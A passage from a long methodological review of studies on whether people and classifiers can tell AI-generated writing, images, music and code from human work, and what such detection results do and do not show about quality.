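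It is also unclear how the warning helped. People who have been warned may ask questions designed to expose a chatbot and pay attention to odd replies. Or they may only become more willing to answer "AI", which would raise the score of someone who had assumed every partner was human. Readers would need the hit and false alarm rates for both groups to distinguish between these explanations.

Scarfe and colleagues gave the exam markers at the University of Reading no warning, and the markers flagged only 4 of the 63 AI scripts. But staff regularly discussed the use of ChatGPT in exams, and the standard guidance was to look for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material from outside the course, or cited sources that didn't support the claims. Some markers ran exam questions through ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious scripts. Flagging a script could start a misconduct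 case against a student, whereas a wrong answer in an online quiz has no consequences, so a marker might have thought a script was probably by AI and still decided not to flag it.

The 6% detection rate therefore measures how often the examination system caught these scripts, not how well the markers could recognise GPT-4's writing. The same markers might have done much better if someone had asked them to sort 63 AI scripts from 63 student scripts.

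Scarfe and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers almost exactly as it wrote them. When they needed several answers to one question, they generated more and discarded none. They think real cheating would be even harder to catch, because students could edit the answers. That is plausible, although a student in a hurry might leave in a more obvious sign of AI use.

### Longer works

A longer text gives readers more evidence, as do several essays from one source. If each passage gives an independent clue of the same strength, d′ grows with the square root of the length. A reader with 55% accuracy on 100 words would then reach about 60% on 400 words and 69% on 1,600.

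Real texts usually offer less than this because passages from one text tend to share the same style, so the fifth may add little to the first four. Readers may also stop paying attention. A long text can also contain one decisive mistake, which can make accuracy jump instead of rising gradually.

Markers in the Reading exams were no better at spotting longer AI scripts, but there were too few scripts to rule out a benefit from length. They flagged four of the 46 short-answer scripts, which had four answers of up to 200 words each, and none of the 17 essays, which were about 1,500 words long. If they had been as likely to flag an essay as a short-answer script, they would still have missed all 17 essays about 21% of the time.

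Jones and Bergen repeated their Turing test with 15-minute conversations instead of five-minute ones to see whether length mattered. Interrogators still did no better than guessing against GPT-5 or Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B with the slang-using persona. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available, but LLaMA was the same in both experiments. Interrogators recruited online correctly chose the human over LLaMA in 35% of the five-minute games and 44% of the 15-minute ones. Their accuracy against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, also rose from 73% to 83%. Each increase is small enough to be chance, so the extra ten minutes may have helped somewhat or not at all.

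### More judges cannot replace more works

The results from a few works often don't carry over to everything a generator can make. The interval around the average accuracy on AI images in the Northwestern study implies a standard deviation of about 16 points between images. If another generator's images vary as much, and researchers draw a random sample of them, the number of images limits how precise their estimate can be:

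| AI images shown | Approximate 95% margin of error, even with unlimited judges |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | ±22 points |
| 5 | ±14 points |
| 10 | ±10 points |
| 50 | ±4 points |
| 450 | ±1.5 points |

Högemann and colleagues' 29% recognition rate for FLUX.1-dev is based on five images. Even if those images were a random sample, the rate would be uncertain by about 14 points. *Echoes of Humanity* collected thousands of AI songs but used only five in its random pairs. The Deezer survey used two. Songs may vary more or less than images, but either way, two or five are too few to describe a generator.

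A larger sample doesn't correct for selection. The 450 curated images give a precise estimate for images that Kamali's team would pick, and adding another 450 chosen the same way would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the figure for typical output. Estimating that figure also requires typical prompts. A random sample of images from the prompt "portrait of a woman" would show how recognisable those portraits are, but not how recognisable group scenes are.

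Readers can also confuse results per image with results per judgement. Kellogg Insight reports that people could distinguish real from fake in "about five out of every six images", but participants were right in about three of every four judgements. The larger figure probably comes from the finding that people did no better than guessing on 17% of the AI images. If so, it means that people did better than guessing on the other 83%, not that 83% of their judgements were right.

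### Best case, typical output or everyday encounter

| Question | Works to show | What judges should know | Closest example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can AI work fool people at its best? | Curated works from the best prompts | That some works are by AI | Pavão's images, 54% accuracy |
| How recognisable is typical AI work? | Random outputs from prompts that people really use | That some works are by AI | Köbis and Mossink's random poems, 65.5% accuracy |
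| How often do people notice AI work in everyday life? | AI and human works in their usual setting and proportions | Nothing beyond what they would normally know | The Reading exams, 4 of 63 AI scripts flagged |

The findings in these examples apply only to the generator and setting studied. For instance, the GPT-2 poems were random outputs, but the researchers chose the opening lines, and few people ever used GPT-2 to continue a poem by Maya Angelou.

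A sound claim specifies which works it covers. "People could barely recognise the most realistic of several Midjourney portraits" is a fair summary of Pavão's result, but his title, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, extends that result to AI images in general. The opposite mistake is to conclude from a high score on random outputs that people are safe from a forger, who can make a hundred images and use only the most convincing one.

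In a sound study, researchers would publish their prompts and report how many outputs they generated for each work they showed and who chose which to show. To answer more than one of these questions at once, they could collect 200 prompts from people who use an image generator and run each one 12 times. One group of judges would see the first image from each prompt, and another would see the image that an independent person found most convincing. The difference between the groups' results would show how much curation matters for that generator.

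To test everyday viewing, the researchers could mix the same images with real photographs in an ordinary-looking news feed, then ask people afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong. They should also count how often people say that a real photograph seemed wrong.

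## Inferring that AI work is as good as human work

A reader who can't tell which of two stories an AI wrote may still like one more than the other. For *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 905 people read AI-generated and human-written stories and guess the origin of each, and the participants did no better than chance. In a separate experiment, 1,498 people each read one story, and those given an AI-generated story rated it as better and more absorbing than those given a human-written one. In the published version, the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026).

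The Star's headline, *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), is based on people's guesses about which stories were AI-generated. But if people reliably rated the AI stories higher, they could discriminate a little between the two kinds, because answering "AI" for the stories they liked most would have been slightly more accurate than chance.

Detection is one of four measurements that often get merged in claims about quality:

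| Measurement | What it records |
| --- | --- |
| Detection | Whether people label AI and human works correctly |
| Blind preference | Which work people choose when nobody tells them who made it |
| Expert assessment | How people trained in the field judge the work |
| Effect on the audience | What the work does for people, such as calming them or making them buy another |

People who are bad at detecting AI work can still prefer human work. Köbis and Mossink's readers could barely identify the best of GPT-2's poems as AI-generated, but they preferred the human poem in most pairs. Experts and the public can disagree. Ordinary readers rated ChatGPT's poems above those of well-known poets, while Davis called ChatGPT's poems incompetent and banal.

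People's behavior can differ from their ratings of a work. The Conversation's *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who knew an AI had written a story rated it lower than people who thought a human had, but were willing to spend as much time and money on it.

### The case for hiding the author

The best argument for blind tests is that people mark work down when they hear that an AI made it, a change in ratings called a disclosure effect. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. The participants read poems and short fiction by ChatGPT. The researchers typically told some of them that the author was an AI and others that it was a person.

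Readers gave ratings that were 6.2% lower on average when they believed an AI was involved, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. On a seven-point scale, that would lower a score of 5.0 to about 4.7. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, giving the AI human traits and presenting the text as a collaboration, but nothing reliably removed the penalty.

An effect of 6% is small, but so are many of the differences researchers want to measure. In *Bot or not*, readers rated the AI stories higher in quality than the human ones by about the same amount. If they had known who wrote the stories, they might have rated the two kinds equally, and a researcher might have concluded that they were equally good.

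Without a third group that saw no label, the comparison can't show whether the AI label lowered ratings or the human label raised them. But the words were the same, so the difference came from what readers believed. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports the same pattern for human-written stories.

Telling people that a work is AI-generated doesn't always lower their ratings of it. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) summarises three studies of AI music by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. When asked in general terms, 88% of consumers said they preferred music made by people. After listening for up to a minute, people rated an AI-generated song as highly when it was labelled "AI" as when it was labelled "human-made". They were still 15–25% less willing to endorse the AI music, for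 example by sharing it or exploring the artist's other work. A parallel test with poetry did not show this pattern.

The university's summary doesn't report how closely the ratings matched or whether the researchers used an equivalence test, so a small penalty may remain. But if the result is right, hiding the label matters less in a study of how much people enjoy a song than in a study of whether they will recommend it.

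The other argument for blind tests is that a difference a reader doesn't notice may not matter to that reader. If someone wants only an absorbing story for a train journey, and an AI story absorbs them as much as a human one would, it is hard to say what they have missed. This seems right for a lot of light fiction and background music. But the argument applies only to what the reader wanted from the work, and only to the readers the researchers tested.

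### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, gave two groups the same blind test and got opposite answers. The groups were 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers recruited through Prolific.

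The MFA writers also produced the human texts. For each of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, three MFA writers each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style. They received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the passage. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions.

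Readers then saw one human passage and one AI passage and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original excerpt and chose the passage closer to its style. MFA writers never judged their own work.

In the second half of the study, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the existing model further on chosen texts. They made 30 versions, each trained on the complete works of one living author, except the excerpts the task was based on.

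| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompting, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Ordinary prompting, better written | 27% | 57% |
| After fine-tuning, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| After fine-tuning, better written | 58% | 70% |

With ordinary prompting, the trained readers clearly preferred the human writing, while the general readers slightly preferred the AI's and saw no difference in style. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing, although the trained readers' preference on quality was modest.

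The paper gives the main results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they are. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, its odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and the odds for the human passage are (1 − p) ÷ p. The reported ratio divides the first by the second:

odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p))²

The trained readers' odds ratio of 8.16 for style after fine-tuning therefore means they chose the AI passage 74% of the time, or nearly three times as often as the human one. This formula reproduces all four percentages the paper reports for the fine-tuned model. The table's percentages for ordinary prompting come from applying it to the other odds ratios. The paper describes the trained readers' initial preference for human writing as "six- to eight-fold", but they chose the human passage only about 2.5 to 2.8 times as often as the AI one.

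The general readers also disagreed a lot with one another. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. With ordinary prompting, kappa for writing quality was 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among trained readers. The general readers' 57% therefore averages the choices of people with very different tastes. It may help a publisher predict sales, but it is weak evidence that the AI passages met any shared standard of good writing.

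Fine-tuning also made the AI passages much harder for software to recognise. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from ordinary prompting and 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. According to the abstract, preferences reversed because fine-tuning removed recognisable AI habits such as clichés. The evidence for that explanation is limited. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detector scores and the trained readers' choices, and the three stylistic features the researchers measured, including clichés, together accounted for only about 25%.

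The results after fine-tuning also depend on only 30 AI passages, one per author. The researchers compared each with three human passages. Readers chose the AI's writing more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors, which suggests that a few lucky passages don't explain the result. But that count combines both groups of readers, and general readers made seven of every eight judgements.

The human passages were imitations by talented students and recent graduates, so the study doesn't show that GPT-4o wrote as well as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. The researchers had the authors' original excerpts but left them out of the quality comparison. They also fine-tuned the models on every book by the author being imitated, but gave the human writers only 20 excerpts. The comparison is fair for judging what a publisher could get for its money, but less fair for judging whether AI can write as well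 as a person who knows an author's work thoroughly.

In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), 20 readers compared two stories by ChatGPT-4o with one by Alberto Moravia, an established author, and modestly preferred the AI's. One story is not enough to represent Moravia's work, and 20 readers are too few to measure a modest preference well.

### The New York Times quiz

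In March 2026, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of The New York Times published an online quiz called "Who's a Better Writer: A.I. or Humans?" Readers saw five pairs of short passages and chose the one they preferred from each pair. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI-generated text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, who cite the quiz as support for their own findings.

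The blogger mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, quotes the newspaper's explanation that it had asked AI to choose "an existing piece of strong writing" and then write its own version. So the AI seems to have picked its own opponents. A post on the forum LessWrong, *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, names the model as Claude Opus 4.5 and lists the results for each pair:

| Human passage | Readers who preferred the AI's version |
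| --- | --- |
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 48% |

The average of these five figures is 51%, not 54%. The Times may have counted the readers who chose the AI in at least three pairs, or the results may have changed as more people answered. Without the Sagan passage, the average is 48%, so which side is ahead depends on that one pair.

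With 86,000 readers, sampling error in the readers' average is only about a third of a percentage point. But the pairs also vary, so if they were a random sample of similar pairs, the average for all such pairs could be anywhere from about 41% to 61%. The pairs weren't a random sample, and the human writers couldn't choose passages that would do well out of context.

Many readers may also have been choosing between subjects. McCarthy's passage about war was paired with Claude's about a ruined church, and Bishop's about a fish on a hook with Claude's about the burial of an owl. The test also wasn't blind for readers who recognised a famous passage. FlowingData (2026) objects that such short passages don't need sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favour human writers.

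The Times told people who preferred the AI's writing in its quiz that this didn't make AI "better", but did "suggest that the gap is closing", according to a comment on *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*. A single quiz can't show that the gap is closing, because the Times would have needed to run the same test on an older model and compare the results.

The LessWrong discussion also shows that we learn little from a vote about why one passage is better. The post's author, who claims no expertise in literature, praises Mantel's paragraph because each sentence supports the one before, and complains that no sentence in Claude's version does. A commenter replies that Claude's paragraph is about writing that has several meanings at once, and that it has several meanings itself. A critic could weigh those readings against the text, but the quiz would count each as one vote.

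### Whether preference follows the guessed author

The Times told readers to choose the passage they liked, regardless of how it "may have been written". But readers knew that one passage in each pair was by AI, and many must have tried to guess which. The journalist Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, argues that such guesses may largely determine the preferences, because people want to prefer human writing and have mistaken ideas about what AI writing looks like. They may therefore decide that the smoother passage is human and prefer it for that reason.

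Porter and Machery think that their poetry readers first liked a poem and then concluded that a person wrote it, not the other way around. Both explanations predict that people will tend to like the works they take for human, so that pattern doesn't show which is right.

A music experiment that varied the labels gives better evidence. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, played 152 people two pairs of instrumental tracks, one pair meant to be calming and the other upbeat. In each pair, one track came from the AI music generator Suno and the other from a producer at Myndstream, a company that makes music for relaxation and wellbeing. The researchers randomly assigned each listener to see correct labels, reversed labels or no labels.

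| Labels | Preferred the AI's calm track | Preferred the AI's upbeat track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 41% | 37% |
| None | 69% | 39% |
| Reversed | 72% | 50% |

Reversing the labels raised the AI's share by 31 points for the calm tracks and 13 for the upbeat ones, so beliefs about the author affected what people preferred. The results from the group without labels fit Read's argument well. About 77% of them took the AI's calm track for human, and their preferences were close to those of people told it was human. They were much better at identifying the upbeat tracks, which 57% labelled correctly, and their preferences between those tracks were close to those of people given the correct labels.

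But the study used only two pairs of tracks and about 50 people in each group, so this match could be partly luck. Even with correct labels, 41% preferred the AI's calm track, so beliefs about the author can't fully explain which tracks people preferred.

*Bot or not* also counts against the strongest version of Read's argument. The researchers randomly told people that a story was by a human or by ChatGPT, regardless of which had written it. People rated stories higher when told that a human wrote them, as Read would expect, but they also rated the AI-generated story higher overall. Guesses about the author can't easily explain the second result if people believed what they were told, though some may not have.

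A more direct test would show two groups of readers pairs of texts, one by AI and one by a person. Researchers would tell one group that people wrote all the texts, and the other that AI wrote one text in each pair, without saying which. If Read is right, the AI's lead should shrink or disappear in the first group. Researchers could also train some readers with feedback, as Milička and colleagues did, and then ask which of two new texts they prefer. Readers who have learned to guess correctly should switch to the human texts if they prefer whichever text they think a person wrote, but their preferences should stay much the same if they just like smooth writing.

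In a study of quality, hiding the author removes prejudice only if people can't guess who it is. Prejudice against AI can still affect their choices if they usually guess correctly, and it helps the AI if they usually guess wrong, as the poetry readers did. Researchers should therefore ask people to guess the author after they rate the work, and check whether the result holds among those who had no idea.

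Using AI judges wouldn't avoid the problem. According to Read, who cites work by Wouter Haverals, AI models favour texts labelled as human-written even more than people do. Haverals (2025) points out in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* that what a text means to readers depends partly on who they think wrote it and why.

Read also points out that developers train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. A quick comparison of two short texts closely resembles that training, so it may be where AI writing does best. A good result there could easily not hold for a whole novel.

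### Liking a track and finding it effective

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri also asked which track in each pair better conveyed the intended emotion. Across all groups, people preferred the AI track in 51% of choices and the human track in 43%, but they judged the AI track more effective at conveying the emotion in 34% and the human track in 59%. The rest were undecided. Of the 20 people who were given no labels and preferred the AI's upbeat track, 13 said the human one was more effective.

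That is consistent, because people can enjoy a song that doesn't give them energy, or find a dull one relaxing. A company that sells music to reduce anxiety should care more about whether its music does that than about which track listeners prefer in a test.

The MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say* presents this as a gap between feelings and statements, but both figures come from what listeners said. The researchers didn't record heart rate or any other physical response. They did ask listeners to rate their emotions right after each track, which is closer to measuring an effect. Listeners reported feeling more energetic after the human upbeat track than after the AI one, except in the group with reversed labels. The human and AI calm tracks did not differ significantly in how relaxed they made listeners feel.

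Most of the human advantage seems to come from the upbeat pair. Among listeners who were given no labels, 51% found the AI's calm track more effective than the human one, but only 12% preferred its upbeat track in the same way. A different upbeat track from Suno might have changed the result considerably, especially since the researchers used the first output instead of choosing among several.

Participants also completed a standard anxiety questionnaire before and after the session. Scores fell for 74 people, rose for 50 and stayed the same for 28. Everyone heard both AI and human music during the session, so these scores can't show which kind was more calming. Myndstream also had an interest in the outcome. It supported the research with a gift, employed one of the two authors, wrote the briefs for the music and composed the human tracks. The study is good evidence that the music people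 prefer can differ from the music that works best, but weak evidence that human music is generally more effective.

### Unsigned poems and perfect forgeries

Long before AI could produce art, critics and philosophers argued about what people can learn from judging it blind. In the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards gave his Cambridge audience, mostly students, poems without the poets' names and asked them to return written comments a week later. He published the results in *Practical Criticism* (1929). Many readers disliked poems by John Donne and Gerard Manley Hopkins, while a sentimental one by the army chaplain G. A. Studdert Kennedy did well.

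Richards treated the comments as evidence about the readers, rather than concluding that Studdert Kennedy was the better poet, and used them to catalogue the ways reading goes wrong. Some readers had failed to work out what a poem literally said, and others had reacted to a familiar theme with a ready-made feeling. The experiment supports hiding the author's name, because it suggests that people often rely on reputation. It also suggests that an untrained majority can be wrong about a poem, so winning its vote doesn't establish quality. A commenter on Read's essay notes that Richards at least gave his readers whole poems, while the Times gave isolated passages.

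In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman imagined a viewer who has a Rembrandt and a perfect forgery side by side, knows which is which, and can't see any difference. Goodman argued that the pictures can still differ aesthetically for that viewer, even before the viewer can see any difference. Knowing that one is a forgery is a reason to think that the viewer might learn to tell them apart by looking. It also changes how the viewer looks at the pictures now, because comparing them becomes practice in seeing the difference.

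Goodman's historical example was Han van Meegeren, whose fake Vermeers fooled experts in the 1930s. Once people knew which pictures were his and could look at them together, even non-experts could recognise his style. Something similar happened when Milička's participants got feedback on AI texts, and Davis expects the same with ChatGPT's poems.

One reply draws on the philosopher Monroe Beardsley's view that two works can't differ in aesthetic value unless they differ in something people can perceive. On this view, the chance of seeing a difference later is a good reason to keep looking, but it doesn't make the pictures differ in value now. If nobody ever finds a difference, there was never one that mattered aesthetically. Goodman's argument also doesn't show that the original is better, and he didn't claim that it was.

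The reply seems right about what today's viewer gets from looking at the two pictures. Goodman still identifies a real weakness in inferring equal quality from people's failure to detect a difference, because failing to see one today is poor evidence that they never will. But neither side of this debate quite applies to most AI writing. The passages in the Times quiz were not perfect copies of anything. Readers could see that the words were different, and the question was whether the differences made one passage better.

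People may also value a work partly for what its maker achieved. Denis Dutton argued in "Artistic Crimes" (1979) that a forgery is objectionable because it misrepresents how a work was made and therefore what the artist achieved. If that is right, some of the disclosure effect isn't prejudice. Raj, Berg and Seamans found that readers gave AI-labelled writing lower ratings partly because it seemed less authentic. If a reader values a poem about grief because a grieving person wrote it, the label gives them relevant information that a blind test would hide. But it would be a mistake for them to judge the poem's rhymes as worse because of the label.

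### What to add to a detection result

By itself, a sound detection result supports a claim about what people notice. Claims about quality need more evidence:

| Claim | What it needs |
| --- | --- |
| These readers would not notice if AI works replaced human ones | A detection study with an equivalence test, in realistic conditions |
| These readers like the AI works as much | Blind ratings with an equivalence test, and a check on whether readers guessed the author |
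| The AI works meet a professional standard | Trained assessors who give reasons, and human works that meet the standard |
| The AI works do their job as well | A measurement of that job, such as whether people feel calmer or finish the book |
| The AI works are as valuable as human ones | All the evidence relevant to their purpose, and an argument about whether it matters who made them |

A finding that people can't tell AI works from human works can sometimes be strong evidence that they like both equally, because people who respond to both in the same way can't consistently prefer either. But accuracy near 50% doesn't establish that people respond in the same way, so researchers have to measure liking directly.

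Suppose a magazine wants to know whether AI could write its short stories. It could take 100 stories it has accepted and have an AI write 100 more from similar outlines, without picking the best outputs. Subscribers would read whole stories with no mention of AI, rate them, and say at the end who they thought wrote them. The magazine would also record whether subscribers finished each story and came back for the next issue. Its editors would assess the same stories without knowing who wrote them, and explain their decisions.

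The magazine should then repeat the test with honest labels, since its subscribers would probably find out eventually that some stories were written by AI. If the AI stories did as well as the human ones in the blind test but lost readers once labelled, they would be good enough to enjoy but might still be bad for the magazine.

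## Code, proofs and commissioned work that can be tested directly

People can check whether a program works by running it, no matter who wrote it. Readers comparing two stories have no such test, so blind preference matters much more in the arts. Researchers have asked programmers to guess whether code came from a person or an AI only a handful of times, mostly with AI models from 2023 or earlier.

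### Programmers guessing who wrote the code

In an online survey in March 2023, 27 developers with at least five years' experience labelled 50 items "human", "ChatGPT" or "unclear". They were right 47.1% of the time on items that contained only code. As with the Finnish Turing test, this figure shouldn't be compared with 50%, because the developers could answer "unclear".

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, ran a similar survey in April 2023. They took functions, which are short, self-contained pieces of a program, from open-source projects and had GPT-3.5 write a version of each from a description. 21 Python developers and 23 Java developers each judged 20 functions, half of them written by the AI and all shown without comments. The Python group was right 50% of the time and the Java group 49.75%. Together, the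 two groups called 41% of the AI functions and 42% of the human ones AI-generated, so their d′ was almost zero. But their 880 answers cover only 40 functions, and a different 40 might have been easier to tell apart.

Teachers did better with student assignments. In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?*, Wang, Akins and colleagues (2023) gave 10 instructors and teaching assistants 32 solutions to introductory programming assignments, 14 of them by ChatGPT. The teachers caught 69% of the AI solutions and wrongly suspected 22% of the student solutions. The paper gives the accuracy as 69%, but those two rates imply an accuracy of about 74% and a d′ of about 1.3. ChatGPT's tidy code probably stands out more among beginners' assignments than among functions from published software. The teachers also knew what the course had covered, so a method students hadn't learned yet was a clue.

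*Beyond Generating Code* (2023) reported that teaching fellows on a data visualisation course also identified GPT's homework with high accuracy, although GPT had produced 8 of the 12 submissions they marked "maybe human".

In *The Perfection Paradox*, Ahmad, Macvean and colleagues (2026) showed 16 experts three specifications for an API, the set of commands that one program offers to others. Professional engineers had written two, and a version of GPT-4o trained on Google's design rules had written the third. Only 3 of the 16 experts (19%) identified the AI's specification. This result is consistent with guessing, because if all 16 had guessed at random, each with a 33% chance of being right, three or fewer would be right about 17% of the time. Ahmad and colleagues, however, describe the result as significantly below chance.

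Excluding the teaching fellows, these participants total 97, compared with 12,500 in Microsoft's image quiz. The newest model they judged was GPT-4o, from 2024. This is very little evidence, and it can't show how well programmers would recognise code written by the models of late 2026.

### Classifiers and unfamiliar code

Software can find differences that the developers missed. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on about 400,000 pairs of functions. It correctly labelled 97.3% of new Python functions and 96.4% of new Java ones, again with no comments in the code. The total variation distance for those functions is therefore at least about 0.93, although the developers' d′ was zero.

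Some of the differences were simple. GPT-3.5's Python functions averaged 8 lines, compared with 14 for the human ones, and had longer names. GPT-3.5 saw only a description of each function, not the project it belonged to, so the classifier may partly have recognised code written without that context.

In *Is This You, LLM?*, Gurioli, Gabbrielli and Zacchiroli report that their classifier distinguished AI-written from human-written code with an average accuracy of 84.1% across ten programming languages. All the AI code came from one model, StarCoder2, so the result doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be on code from other models.

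Classifiers that distinguish AI code from human code can perform much worse on unfamiliar code. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on solutions to algorithm puzzles in three languages. They measured performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to performance on AI code and on human code.

| Code in the test | Average macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
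| Puzzle solutions in the same languages | 0.63 |
| Puzzle solutions in other languages | 0.42 |
| Research code and general software in the same languages | 0.20 |
| Research code and general software in other languages | 0.21 |

None of the trained classifiers beat random guessing, which scored about 0.46 on the whole test. All of them mistook some of the same human programs for AI code, so if a school used a second detector to check a suspicion, it could easily repeat the first one's error.

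*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) reports that two existing detectors, GPTSniffer and DetectCodeGPT, scored 50% because they labelled almost everything as AI-generated. GPTSniffer had reached about 96% on Python functions without comments when Xu and colleagues trained it on their own collection. Djire's test doesn't establish his conclusion that detectors go out of date as AI models change, though it may well be true, because GPTSniffer also failed on code from ChatGPT, which it was designed to recognise. The test also used only 18 human-written programs.

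### Two functions that look alike

The two Python functions below look for a port number, which identifies where a program accepts connections. Each checks one setting, then a second, and returns −1 if it finds neither.

```python
def find_port_a(settings):
    for name in ["ADMIN_PORT", "PORT"]:
        value = settings.get(name)
        if value:
            return int(value)
    return -1

def find_port_b(settings):
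    for name in ["ADMIN_PORT", "PORT"]:
        value = settings.get(name)
        if value is not None:
            return int(value)
    return -1
```

| ADMIN_PORT | PORT | Function A | Function B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8080 | 9000 | 8080 | 8080 |
| missing | 9000 | 9000 | 9000 |
| missing | missing | −1 | −1 |
| present but empty | 9000 | 9000 | crashes |

Function A treats an empty setting as missing and moves on to the next one. Function B accepts the empty setting and then crashes because it can't turn empty text into a number.

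This is a simplified version of a real pair of functions that Xu and colleagues published. In the Java original, the human's function skips an empty setting, while ChatGPT's function crashes on one. A programmer who correctly guessed that ChatGPT wrote the second function still wouldn't know about the fault, but running the function with an empty setting would reveal it, even if nobody knew who wrote it.

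The test helps only if somebody thinks of it. A team that tried just the first three rows would have approved both functions.

Programmers can look for security flaws in similar ways, by running software that searches for known weaknesses or by attacking the program themselves. If someone can get into an account by typing a database command into the password box, the login page is unsafe whether a person or an AI wrote it.

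Knowing that an AI wrote the code can still help developers check and repair it. Vanderbilt University's *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) describes a study in which 28 developers checked and repaired code by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The researchers told half of them where the code came from, and the others often didn't realise that an AI had written it. The developers who knew performed better but had a heavier workload.

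Authorship also matters when a teacher suspects cheating, but whether the student understands the work may matter more, and that can be tested directly. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an automated oral exam on students' submitted programs. One student's code showed strong signs of AI generation, but the student scored 92 when questioned about it. Another student couldn't explain a command in their own loop and said they hadn't written that line. The system passed that case to staff, and its finding about authorship did not affect the grade.

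### Code that other people have to read

A program that passes its tests can still be hard to change, and somebody will usually have to change it later. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether beginners could understand AI-written code. Its 32 participants had finished one introductory Python course. In each of five tasks, they read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read code written by Meta's Code Llama and predicted what that code would do.

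The students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the programs. The researchers had chosen faulty code for half of the tasks. One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and sort the results, so "cat, dog" should become "god, tac". A faulty version reversed the words again after sorting, so it returned "dog, cat". Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same answer at least once for a description and for code that did not match it, which suggests that they often assumed the code was right.

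The study had no human-written code for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI code is harder to understand. More than half of the students said the code used Python features they didn't know, and a professional's code might have caused the same trouble. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports that experienced programmers also miss faults when they judge AI output by reading it.

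Direct comparisons with human code have had mixed results. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that AI and human code were about equally readable overall but had different kinds of problems. In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025), the AI's code had fewer bugs, but some of its solutions to competition-level problems had critical structural faults that the human solutions did not. Experts in the API study rated the AI's specification for a children's social network above both human ones on 10 of 11 measures, although it gave parents no way to block categories of content.

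Developers may also prefer a program that does worse on tests. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) had three AI models write a program that builds an evolutionary tree from DNA, then asked developers to review the results.

| Program by | Tests passed, out of 7 | Developers who would choose to work with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6 |

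Only ten developers replied, so the six-to-four split could easily be luck. Still, developers could reasonably prefer the program with more failures if its structure made those failures easier to fix. Every program failed the same two tests, probably because the instructions didn't make clear what the researchers wanted.

Labels can affect these opinions too. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) cites an earlier study in which software engineers rejected more patches when the patches were labeled as machine-written. In its own experiment with developers who were used to AI, the AI label did not bias ratings of identical code, but a label giving the author's seniority did. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment with 385 developers in which the AI label had no statistically supported effect on whether they accepted a change.

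A better test of maintainability would be to ask developers to add the same feature to an AI-written program and a human-written one, without telling them which is which. Researchers could record how long the work takes and how many tests the new versions pass.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

A proof covers every case, including inputs that no test has tried. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes an argument in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If every step passes, the theorem is proved, even if mathematicians cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote the argument.

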